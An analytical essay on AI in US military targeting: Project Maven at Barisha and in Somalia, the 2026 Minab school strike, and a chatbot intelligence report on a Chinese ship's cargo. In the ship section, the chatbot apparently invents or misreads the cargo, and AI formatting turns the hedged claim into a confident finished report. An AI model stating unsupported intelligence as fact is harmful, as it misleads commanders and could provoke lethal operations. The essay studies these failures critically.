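On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided al-Baghdadi's compound near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. Most of the surveillance aircraft were watching the compound. About 300 metres away, three men were driving through the village in a van. Shabibi (2026), drawing on Manson's book, reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven then detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

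The strike killed two cousins, whom Airwars names as Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30. It blew off the right arm of their friend Barakat Ahmad Barakat and partly disabled his left hand. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon official who had investigated strikes in Syria for the United Nations, examined photographs of shrapnel for NPR (2019) and concluded that it appeared to come from a type of rocket that American helicopters fire.

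Barakat told NPR (2023) that all three were labourers at an olive press and that his friends were driving him home by the shortest route, which ran through Barisha. He said they did not know that al-Baghdadi or American troops were nearby. Relatives told NPR (2020) that the cousins had run a van service, and Barakat said there were no weapons in the van. Both descriptions of the cousins' work may well be true, since men with a van could also work at an olive press during the harvest, and in neither account were they fighters.

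General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, did not mention the van in his account of the raid until a reporter asked about it. According to NPR, he then called it "one of the vehicles that displayed hostile intent" and said it had come towards American forces, who destroyed it. Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*, whose author works for Airwars, reports that the military later examined evidence from NPR and Airwars and concluded in a 14-page review that the raid had harmed no civilians. The Pentagon opened a second review after a further NPR investigation but never released the results.

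### From "vehicle" to "threat"

Both sides agree that the van existed, and news photographs showed its wreck. If it was the vehicle that Maven marked, the detection was correct. Shabibi treats them as the same vehicle, which is likely, although McKenzie's phrase "one of the vehicles" means Maven could have marked a different one. People judged the van to be hostile, and no published account suggests that Maven did.

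NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) sets out the reasons for the strike given in the military's report. Fighters had opened fire on American troops, who fired back. The van then passed through the same spot and drove towards other troops down the road. An aircraft fired warning shots about 50 feet in front of the van and attacked it when it kept going.

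The driver's failure to stop was the core of the Pentagon's case. But NPR (2023) found that aerial photographs in the military's own report show the aircraft hit the van in the same place where the warning shots had landed. The van had therefore travelled only about 15 metres since the warning. At 40 kilometres an hour, that takes 1.4 seconds, about as long as a surprised driver needs to start braking. If 95% of attackers and 90% of innocent drivers would still be moving after so short a time, the van's failure to stop multiplies the odds of an attack by less than 1.06. The warning shots gave the men almost no chance to show that they were harmless, so the military's case rested largely on the van's location and direction, which would have been the same for a man driving home along that road.

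This does not prove that the crew acted in bad faith. They were protecting troops who had just come under fire, and they would have had just as little time with a real car bomb. Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, told NPR that the strike appeared to be one of many cases in which American forces had killed civilians "falsely viewed as a threat", as Common Dreams reports. That pattern is about 20 years old and began long before Maven.

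Maven may still have contributed to the deaths, because the commander could not have called in a strike on the van at that moment if nobody had noticed it. The van might otherwise have driven past, or the troops on the road might have seen it at closer range and fired anyway. But there is no evidence of automation bias, because nobody is known to have accepted a false output or ignored evidence against a true one.

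A sudden detection also gives observers no record of what the vehicle did earlier. The strike cell in Kabul had followed Ahmadi's car for eight hours, though it misread most of what it saw. At Barisha, most cameras were on the compound, and the observers had probably not seen the van leave the olive press. The word "vehicle" showed the commander where to look but not who was inside, and higher detection accuracy would not have supplied the missing information.

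### The case for seeing more

Maven's supporters argue that strikes go wrong mainly because people miss things. Cukor wanted AI to help American forces kill fewer civilians, allies and their own troops by mistake. One member of the team who witnessed a friendly-fire incident in 2011 told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot", because it would have recognised patterns that the people there overlooked. Another blamed the resistance at Google for the ten deaths in Kabul, where the strike cell did not have Maven. He wrote that the victims would have lived if the Pentagon had put AI on its drone feeds sooner.

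The claim about Kabul is partly plausible because the cell had overlooked the children at the scene. A detector that marked everyone in the courtyard, even if only as "person", could have given someone a reason to stop. But a box around the white Corolla would have confirmed only what the cell could already see, and the detector would not have corrected the belief that the jugs held explosives.

Whether a detection protects people depends on what the user is looking for. Someone looking for reasons to hold fire can see a mark on the screen as a possible bystander, while a commander whose troops are under fire may see it as another possible attacker. One Google engineer who opposed the company's work on Maven complained that people "always say it will save lives" without saying how. Kraus replies that software can spot civilians whom humans miss, but accepts that the overall effect on civilian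 deaths is unclear, partly because faster targeting can lead commanders to order more strikes.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Shabibi looked for that overall effect in Somalia, where Airwars has compiled records of alleged American strikes since 2007. The analysis compares the two years before Maven arrived in December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the first three rows of figures below, and the last row is calculated from them.

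| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths came with the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. That accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths and leaves 19 to explain. The share of harmful strikes rose from about nine in 64 to at least 31 in 153, but this is weak evidence that the underlying risk increased, because a gap of that size would arise by chance in about one comparison in four if the risk had stayed the same.

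The Trump administration had also loosened the rules. According to The Intercept (2020), the president designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" in March 2017, which removed the requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Officers lower in the chain of command could now approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. General Thomas Waldhauser, then head of US Africa Command, said the looser rules let the military pursue targets more quickly. The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter* quotes him and a man with experience of the strikes, who said there was "almost no quality control" in vetting them and that they went through fewer checks than strikes in Afghanistan.

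The Intercept's *U.S. Air Strikes in Somalia Kill Civilians in Wave of Attacks* (2019) describes a report in which Amnesty International had already blamed the looser rules for misidentifications and deadly mistakes. Africa Command rejected all of the report's findings. The new rules explain the rise in strikes and deaths at least as well as Maven does. They took effect nine months before the software arrived in December 2017, so monthly figures could help separate their effects. A jump in the spring of 2017 would point to the rules, while one that began only in 2018 would be more consistent with Maven. Even then, December 2017 is a doubtful starting point for Maven's influence, because the troops at Baledogle disconnected the first version.

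The records may not be fully comparable. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* explains that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British newsroom, originally gathered much of the information from before 2019. A change of method in the middle of the "after" period could alter the count without any change in actual deaths. The same page estimates at least 91 civilian deaths from declared or likely American actions, whereas Shabibi's two periods total 104 in only four years. Shabibi's newer analysis probably includes less certain allegations or revised records. Official figures are no better as a baseline, since by 2020 Africa Command had admitted killing only four civilians in Somalia, according to The War Horse's *The Surge Nobody's Talking About*.

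Adjusting for the number of strikes could also hide part of Maven's effect, because the programme is meant to find more targets and speed up attacks on them. If it led to strikes that would not otherwise have happened, a fair estimate of its effect should include the civilians killed in them, even if each strike was no more dangerous than before. That would require knowing how many of the 89 additional strikes depended on a detection.

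Shabibi does not claim that Maven caused the increase and calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The investigation concludes only that there is no evidence for the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The Somali figures support that conclusion, although deaths might have risen further without the software. Palantir replied that its technology is critical to protecting civilians in war, but Bot Mutiny's summary of the reply contains no data on this.

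Researchers could run a better test if they had a record of which strikes began with a Maven detection, because they could then compare strikes from the same months under the same rules. The military may not have such a record. In Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), a spokesperson says the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in specific air strikes.

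## The strike on the school at Minab in 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, at least two missiles hit a primary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Unlike the commander at Barisha, who had very little time to judge the van, American intelligence agencies had years to notice that the building on their target list had become a school.

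The Minab strike is a case of target identification. Damage assessment is relevant only to the aftermath, because American officials learned almost at once that they had hit the site but have not yet published their findings.

### A school beside a naval base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") school stood within the outer wall of a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. The building had once belonged to the base. It was converted into a school more than ten years ago, according to the Associated Press (AP) article *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer. Some pupils were children of officers at the base, and others came from the local Baluch minority.

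*How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September. Satellite images showed that walls and separate entrances divided the school from the military area, and that a playground and sports markings had appeared years before the attack. Barracks can also have sports pitches, so the markings alone would not have proved that the building was a school. But Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings, which an analyst could have checked in minutes.

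### The morning of the strike

The first bombs fell on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. Staff at the school in Minab began phoning parents, asking them to collect their children, and at 10:15 state media announced that schools across the country were closing. Many families had not yet arrived when the missiles hit the school.

Airwars has collected witness accounts that put the first impact between 11:16 and 11:20. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, was in the yard with preschool children when a missile hit the school steps. A second hit the building less than a minute later. According to a Red Crescent doctor, staff had moved a group of pupils to the prayer room after the first explosion, and the second missile hit that area.

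Most witnesses describe two missiles, but a spokesman for Iran's education ministry said there were three, and the AP could not verify the number. In September a fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council reported seven detonation points across the school and the base. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes the mission's finding that the school building was "the intended point of impact". According to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026), weapons specialists identified the munition as a Tomahawk cruise missile, which only the United States fired in this war.

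A stray missile is an unlikely explanation, because two missiles that hit the same building within a minute probably went where someone had aimed them, so the mistake was in the choice of aim point.

### How many people died

The published death tolls differ by dozens, partly because they date from different stages of the search:

| Source | People killed | Children |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, 28 February | At least 108 | Not given |
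| Iran's education ministry, 1 March | 149 pupils | 149 |
| Iranian state media, early March | 168 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor, 9 April | 156 | 120 pupils |
| UN fact-finding mission, September | At least 156 | Most |
| Airwars, October | 157 to 168 | 123 |

The doctors were estimating the number of bodies and warned that they had probably missed some. The explosions had left many victims in pieces, and an Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40% could not be identified at first. The prosecutor lowered the official total from 168 to 156 after further investigation, including DNA tests. The new total consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus.

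Airwars has names for all 157 people in its minimum death count, though an older passage on the same page gives 152 dead, 117 of them children. It also reports between 95 and 111 wounded. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* and several other American reports from the spring give a higher figure of at least 175 dead, which the later investigations do not support.

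All these counts depend partly on Iranian sources. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out, and families feared retribution if they spoke. The number 168 also became a political symbol. Iran's footballers wore it on their jackets when they arrived at the World Cup, two months after the prosecutor reduced the toll.

### The note outside the target database

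In 2019 an American analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged it in a digital intelligence tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, explains that the tool was not connected to the official database the military uses to develop targets. Commanders never received the information. Other people reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated the database, which still listed it as a naval facility.

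An American official gave the AP a similar account, saying that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years ago, but that the finding did not spread widely enough among intelligence and military staffs and the people who developed targets did not know about it. The Los Angeles Times report is probably not independent of Bloomberg's, because the DIA sent its reply for the Los Angeles Times story to Bloomberg. The AP's official is nominally a separate source but may have drawn on the same inquiry.

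The target database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. The DIA has spent years trying to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the transition is years behind schedule. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

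Records become unreliable with age, even if every entry was right at first. If 1% of military buildings changed to another use each year, about 68 of 1,000 records would be wrong after seven years without a check, and about 182 after 20 years. Few of those buildings would have become schools. But unless the software shows when each record was last checked, a planner cannot tell an outdated entry from one that an analyst confirmed last week.

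The New York Times reported that the imagery used for Minab was also seven years old. It would date from about 2019, several years after the conversion, and by then the analyst could already see that the site had changed, so the imagery may well have shown the school. The label in the database was older than the imagery, and newer images would have helped only if someone had used them to question the label.

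### The checks before the strike

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how such a site normally reaches a strike plan. The base would have been a deliberate target, meaning one that planners select in advance. US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, keeps a list of these targets that has grown over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. The lawyers would have removed any building they knew to be a school. But if the file listed the school as a naval facility, a lawyer could apply the law correctly and still approve the target.

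Reviewers then recheck the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice an anomaly, they can ask for computer vision software to compare satellite images of the site for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested this comparison for Minab.

Even that comparison might have missed the school. If the software had compared a 2019 image with one from 2026, the walls and playground would probably have been in both, and it could correctly have reported little change. To detect the conversion, it would have needed an image from before the conversion took place, more than ten years ago. A model that classified the current image on its own would have avoided this problem, although it could still have misclassified a small school as a barracks.

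An optional step called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it requested vetting. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and Project Maven's first director, said a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism, and said he could barely find people to do the work in 2017.

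The repeated reviews of the building probably added little, because a reviewer who compares a target plan with the database it came from will approve it. Searching a public map or a list of schools would have been a better second review, even though both sources also contain errors. Some targeting experts want software to do that search automatically and send any conflict to a person.

### Cuts to civilian-protection staff

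A former Pentagon official told the AP that the bombing was a natural result of the Trump administration's cuts to staff working to reduce civilian harm, and of Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Hegseth had sharply reduced the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which the Pentagon created in late 2022 at Congress's direction. According to Wes Bryant, who led the center's assessments of civilian harm, the cuts stopped its work on the Pentagon's no-strike lists, which record protected sites such as schools, hospitals and mosques.

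A current no-strike list could have caught the error, since it is meant to be a check on the target list. But the analyst's note failed to reach the database about six years before Hegseth took office, so the cuts cannot explain how the wrong label survived until then. Bryant also said the lists were already out of date while the office was doing its work. The cuts most likely removed one chance to find the mistake, but nobody has shown that the office would have got to a single school in Minab before the war began.

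### Three accounts of AI's part

Within days, people suspected that AI had played a part in the strike. The Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, whose Claude model it had used in the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military was using AI in Iran. Claude was part of a larger system, the Maven Smart System, as Defense One (2026) explains, so much of the argument about Claude was about Maven. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) reports that senior officials said they relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. The Decoder cites earlier press reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

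In March, former military officials and people familiar with aspects of the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said people had failed to recognise subtle changes in satellite images and had either missed public information about the school or not added it to the database. They also said the military mostly used AI for unknown or moving targets, whereas this base was known and stationary. Albergotti adds that AI would have been unlikely to make the same error, because a closer look at the imagery or an internet search could have exposed it.

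That last claim holds only if someone asked a system to do the search. If the task was to rank the entries in a target list or summarise the files on them, a capable model could have done it well and still passed on the wrong label.

Bloomberg published the second account in September. According to Chennamkulath, officials familiar with the Pentagon's unpublished investigation described a chain of failures: outdated intelligence, the wrong classification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. In October David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, gave a third view, saying he believed a human had made the final decision.

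These accounts mostly concern different stages, so they conflict less than they seem to from the headlines. Albergotti's sources explained where the wrong label came from, Bloomberg's explained why nobody caught it in time, and Petraeus discussed who authorised the attack. People could have left the record uncorrected, software could have flagged it as a high priority, and an officer could then have approved the strike.

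The word "recommended" is ambiguous. Maven may have moved a site towards the top of Central Command's existing list, which would fit what Albergotti's sources said about deliberate targets, or it may have proposed the building based on its own analysis, which would not. These possibilities imply very different faults in the software, and the public evidence does not show which is correct.

Accounts still differ on how much AI mattered. Albergotti wrote that the initial suspicion of AI had proved wrong, while the officials in Bloomberg's account listed reliance on AI as one of the causes. The officials' account deserves more weight because it came six months later and from people closer to the investigation. However, they were anonymous, and blaming software can be convenient for an institution whose staff failed to correct a record for seven years. The law professor Crootof (2026) holds the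 Pentagon responsible regardless of what the software did, and compares Minab with earlier mistaken American strikes, including one in 2015 that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in Afghanistan.

Even if Petraeus is right, his view does little to rule out the software as a contributing cause, because a person can make the final decision and still rely entirely on what the screen shows. If ten reviewers each worked two 12-hour days on a list of 1,000 targets, they would have about 14 minutes per target. That is long enough to spot a playground in a current image, but perhaps not to find a note about it in another agency's tool.

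Speed may also have raised the death toll, apart from any effect on accuracy. Iran had announced the closure of its schools about an hour before the missiles hit, so the building would probably have been almost empty a day later. If the base was targeted on the first morning because of Maven's pace, the software contributed to the deaths even though the error in the record was human. But a naval base near the Strait of Hormuz might have been an early target in any plan.

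### An outdated record, on present evidence

On present evidence, the error at Minab was an outdated record that passed quickly through the targeting process, although several people could have questioned it. The targeted building existed at the recorded coordinates, and the missiles hit it. Nobody has reported that a vision model falsely detected a military object there.

The same classification applies if a language model summarised the file. If the database called the building a naval facility and Claude repeated this, the statement would be false but would match its input, so a test for hallucinations would not flag it. A more accurate object detector would not have helped much either, unless someone had used its output to challenge the record.

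It is harder to tell whether automation bias played a role. Planners who accepted Maven's recommendation without opening a recent image would fit the definition, since contrary evidence was available. But they might have trusted the same entry on a printed list. The target database is also a computer record, and people deferred to it long before Maven existed, much as the British Post Office trusted its accounting system.

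Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), which carries a Reuters story, reports that the UN mission found the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, without sufficiently verifying it. That sounds like a recent tip rather than an old database record, but both may have contributed. A tip about the compound could explain why the Americans attacked it that morning, and the old record could explain why they aimed at the school as one of its buildings. If the tip named the school building itself, however, false intelligence would be a second cause, and a corrected database might not have prevented the strike.

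The mission's evidence on this point is hard to judge. According to Shalev, it interviewed 73 people for its whole report and studied satellite images, videos and munitions, but it wrote to Washington three times and got no reply. Its account of what American planners knew was therefore written without their answers. Its evidence about the school is stronger. It found no sign of military use, and Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) quotes its description of the school as "clearly identifiable".

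The mission also treated the failure to update intelligence as more than an administrative lapse, finding that the United States had known there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and had acted recklessly. It concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" the strike was a war crime, which is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that, in the same document, the mission accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity against its own people. The finding of recklessness depends on what the planners knew. One analyst's awareness of the school does not show that the people who ordered the strike knew about it, though they could have known that their records were often old.

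### What officials knew and what they said

The American military had evidence almost immediately that missiles had struck the site of the school, an official told the AP. When the first reports appeared, commanders knew that they had carried out strikes in the area, but they needed longer to verify Iran's claim that the building was a school and to open a formal investigation.

An ordinary damage assessment would not have revealed the mistake, because it would have shown a supposed naval facility in ruins at the intended aim point. Evidence of the mistake came from Iranian reports, video of the rescue and, eventually, the Pentagon's archives. No damage assessment of the building is public, so what the analysts wrote is unknown.

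President Trump at first tried to blame Iran, while Hegseth said only that the Pentagon was investigating. By mid-March the press had reported a preliminary finding that American forces were probably responsible and had used outdated data. The UN Human Rights Council held an urgent debate, and OHCHR's *Statement by UN Human Rights Chief Volker Türk* called for accountability. On 19 May Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, went a little further in public. According to Airwars, the United States said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base but did not officially admit harming civilians.

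In June, President Trump cited an investigation and said that "nobody" had intentionally attacked a girls' school. That could be true even if planners had mistaken the school for a naval facility, and it does not establish who fired. Around the start of July, Trump told reporters that he had not read the Pentagon's report and added, "I don’t think it was us."

The AP reported at that time that investigators had done much of their work and that Central Command was reviewing the findings. Hegseth promised to release them "when the appropriate time is right". On 13 July lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon publish them (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military had also delayed a review of the intelligence behind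 the strike. By comparison, the Pentagon admitted its mistake 19 days after the Kabul strike.

In October, Hegseth's advisers told staff that the report would not be released until at least after the midterm elections on 3 November, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) attributes this to Bloomberg. In early December, more than nine months after the strike, the Pentagon still had not published the report. It also has not disclosed how many missiles it aimed at the school, which images the reviewers saw or whether anyone requested the optional vetting. The record of what Maven displayed for the building, and when, would help most in judging AI's part, because it could show whether the software ranked a target that people had already chosen or proposed the school as a target.

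## The chatbot report on a Chinese ship's cargo in 2026

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an analyst in US special operations asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The resulting report said the ship was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to board. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, found that the chatbot had misidentified the cargo and called the boarding off. The chatbot appears to have produced the false statement itself, whereas at Minab, in the same war, the wrong label came from people and was years older than the software that may have passed it on.

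This case involves intelligence reporting, not battle damage assessment, because no strike took place. The chatbot's inputs were reportedly documents and intelligence reports rather than imagery.

### What each source told CNN

Almost everything public about the incident comes from one CNN story, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* by Lillis and Cohen (2026), published on 18 September. Its anonymous sources did not all describe the same things. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes the passage that separates them:

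| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship | Four sources |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board | Two sources |
| Military planes were in the air | Two sources, one of whom also described the boarding party |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war" | One source |

The plan to intercept is therefore the best-supported claim, although four people who had all read the same internal review would count as one source. The remark about a war is one person's judgement. CNN itself wrote that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict.

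CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. It also did not say where the ship was heading, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026). The ship's name, the date, the analyst's question and the chatbot's answer are not public. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* says the ship continued on its voyage, but gives no source.

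The analyst's unit is slightly uncertain. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) places the analyst at Special Operations Command and says the information came from the command's Pacific branch, headquartered in Hawaii. Three senators later wrote that the Pacific branch had distributed the report.

Nobody has named the model, and it is unclear whether it was a commercial product or a government one. A former senior official quoted by Ornedo (2026) in *Pentagon Pete's AI Strategy Almost Started War With China* called the internal tools "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick". The chatbot reportedly drew on classified intercepts, which suggests it ran on a government network, but a commercial model could have run there too. A Pentagon strategy from January promised to give staff leading AI models "at all classification levels", according to The Jerusalem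 Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*.

The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN. A defence official later told Ornedo's outlet, the Daily Beast, "we do not comment on specific intelligence reports". No public denial or correction appears to have followed.

### The question about the manifest

A cargo manifest is a carrier's list of what is on board. The analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. This was the first chance to catch the error, since someone could have read the entry itself.

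That may not have been enough, because manifests can be vague and many parts of a uranium enrichment plant have ordinary uses. A manifest might list vacuum pumps, for example, which food-packaging factories also buy. If the analyst asked whether any of the cargo could be useful to a nuclear weapons programme, "yes" would be correct, but that is a much weaker claim than saying the ship was carrying components of such a programme.

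The Maritime Executive writes that the chatbot "made up a conclusion". CNN writes that it "inaccurately identified the material", which could also mean that the chatbot misinterpreted a real item or relied on a false statement in one of its sources. Comparing the report with the manifest would expose an invented item. But a real item, such as the pumps, would be on the manifest, and only someone who knew about enrichment equipment could say how little it proved.

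It is also unknown what the analyst looked at before accepting the answer, so it is unclear whether they showed automation bias. The risk was already familiar. According to the headline of Fortune's *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT* (2024), the agencies said the technology should be treated as a "crazy, drunk friend".

### Open and secret sources in one answer

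The chatbot combined open-source information with secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications). Intelligence analysts normally combine the two, and doing so can strengthen a finding when both sources support the same claim. It can also join unrelated facts. For example, an intercept might mention a buyer, and a website might link a company with a similar name to weapons research. A chatbot can connect these facts in one fluent sentence even though neither source contains the claim that the ship is carrying nuclear components.

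Each step in such an answer may look reasonable while the conclusion is improbable. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the chatbot has identified the item correctly. If it has, there is a 70% chance that the buyer is the suspect company, and if that is right too, a 60% chance that the item is meant for weapons. The probability that all three hold is

0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.336,

or about one in three. An analyst who checks the steps one at a time could accept every one as more likely than not and still pass on a conclusion that is probably false.

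Secrecy makes the answer harder to check. Anyone can open the website, but fewer people are allowed to read the intercept, and the rest have to trust that it supports the claim. If the answer doesn't show which statement came from which source, even a reader with full access has to redo the analysis from the beginning.

### How a finished format hides a single source

The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report. The familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence product, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026).

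Readers had some reason to trust the format. When people wrote such reports, they had to find the sources, read them and fit them under the usual headings, so a finished report was at least weak evidence that a trained person had done that work. A language model can produce the same headings, and imitate the standard phrases for sourcing and confidence, in seconds from any text.

An invented example shows what formatting can remove from a chatbot's answer. Suppose the chatbot first wrote, "The manifest lists vacuum pumps. The buyer's name resembles that of a company linked to weapons research, so the pumps may be intended for a nuclear programme." The formatted version reads, "The vessel is transporting components of a nuclear weapons program." It states the conclusion as fact and leaves out the pumps, the uncertain match between two names and the word "may", any of which a commander could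 have questioned.

The layout can also make one claim look like several, because the title, summary, detailed paragraph and assessment may all repeat the chatbot's answer. A mention of "multiple sources" may refer to everything the chatbot searched, including material unrelated to the cargo. The second use of AI doesn't check the finding unless the model goes back to the evidence. A model given only the finding and an instruction to format it will at best repeat the mistake in a tidier form.

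People lose source information in the same way without software. Within a day of CNN's story, Ynet credited all four sources with the details about the boarding party and the planes, though CNN had each from only two. The Jerusalem Post wrote that a special operations analyst had discovered the problem, but according to CNN, the analyst wrote the report and officials found the problem. Readers could correct both mistakes because CNN's original was public. The officers who received the ship report could not have checked it the same way unless somebody gave them the chatbot's answer.

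Officials discovered only during the final recheck that a chatbot had been used, so at least some of the people planning the operation were trusting what looked like a colleague's work. This was not automation bias on their part. Training them to be sceptical of AI would not have helped, but a label on the report disclosing the use of AI would have.

### Circulation and the last recheck

The report circulated widely within the military, and commanders treated it as accurate. The ship was in Central Command's region, but the information came from the Pacific command, so the officers preparing the operation may never have dealt with the analyst. Any of them could have asked for the original evidence, but each new recipient had reason to assume that someone earlier had already done so.

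If other offices repeated the claim without saying where it came from, commanders could also have mistaken one report for several, though there is no public evidence that this happened.

The report's content probably discouraged delay. The United States was at war with Iran, partly over its nuclear programme, and ignoring a real shipment of weapons components could have been disastrous. High stakes can justify acting on a fairly improbable report, but they are also a good reason to spend an hour checking the evidence first. The Patriot crews had about a minute, but a cargo ship moves slowly enough that an hour would usually have been available.

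It is not known why officials investigated further. They may have had a routine review before any boarding, or one person may have found the claim odd. A routine review would probably catch the next such report, but a chance suspicion might not. It is also unclear how they established that the report was wrong. A lack of supporting evidence would have been enough to stop the operation, but showing that the claim was "entirely false" required some knowledge of the real cargo.

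One success is weak evidence of how often a late recheck works. The official who replied to the Daily Beast said that the military assesses "hundreds of potential threats" on any given day. Nobody has published real error or detection rates, so the rates in this example are invented. If AI helped with 300 reports a day and one in 1,000 contained an error like this, there would be about 110 such errors a year, and a final review that caught 90% of them would miss about 11. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before.

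### The senators' letter

Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate both the ship report and the Minab strike. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter, which attributes the aborted operation to "potential AI-hallucination". The senators also asked whether there had been other serious failures that the public had not heard about. The letter cites press reports for both incidents, so it does not independently confirm CNN's account.

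The senators blame the administration, which they say treats governance as an obstacle to adopting AI quickly. They criticise its revocation of National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 presidential directive on AI in national security. CNN's sources say different parts of the government use different tools under different safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying their output. Schuler points out that the Pentagon's own principles already require military AI to be traceable, but this report reached commanders without a visible trail back to the chatbot.

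The letter asks for standards ensuring that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No review can guarantee that, and reports written entirely by people contain errors too. A requirement to cite a source document for every claim would be easier to enforce, because an inspector could pick a report and check that the cited documents exist and support its claims.

### The same loss in a damage report

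The ship incident gives no error rate for models that read satellite images, but the source of a claim can also be lost in battle damage assessment. A commander who reads "northern hangar destroyed" in a finished report cannot tell whether it came from a person who studied the image or from a vision-language model's guess based on nine blurred pixels.

Damage reports have an advantage because the evidence is often a picture that can be attached to the text. A reader can compare "roof collapsed" with a cropped image in a few seconds, whereas checking an intercept may require a translator and a security clearance. The crop is most useful with the time the satellite took the image, the name of the model, and a note of whether anyone looked at the image before the model described it.

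Mixing sources is also a danger in battle damage assessment. A vision-language model might receive a satellite image together with the pilot's report of a direct hit, and write that the hangar shows "severe damage consistent with a direct hit". The commander would then have a damage assessment that agrees with the pilot's report, but may only be repeating it. Running the model again without the pilot's report would show whether it still reports damage.

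The last recheck is the hardest part to reproduce in battle damage assessment. Acting on the claim about the ship would have required a dangerous operation, so people had a reason to look again, and a boarding party would have seen the cargo for itself. A false report of destruction gives nobody a similar reason to recheck, so someone would have to schedule the second look, for instance by comparing a random 20 of every 400 "destroyed" reports with the original images. If one report in ten were wrong and the reviewers recognised every mistake they saw, a sample of 20 would have about an 88% chance of including at least one error.

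## Experiments on whether people defer to a machine's identification

Having a person check a machine's report helps only if that person is willing to disagree with it. Three recent experiments measured this willingness, two in identifying aircraft from pictures and one in approving proposed air strikes. None tested damage assessment. The results give little sign that military personnel defer to machines more than to people. Yet Israeli intelligence officers have described spending about 20 seconds on each person that an AI system marked for killing in Gaza.

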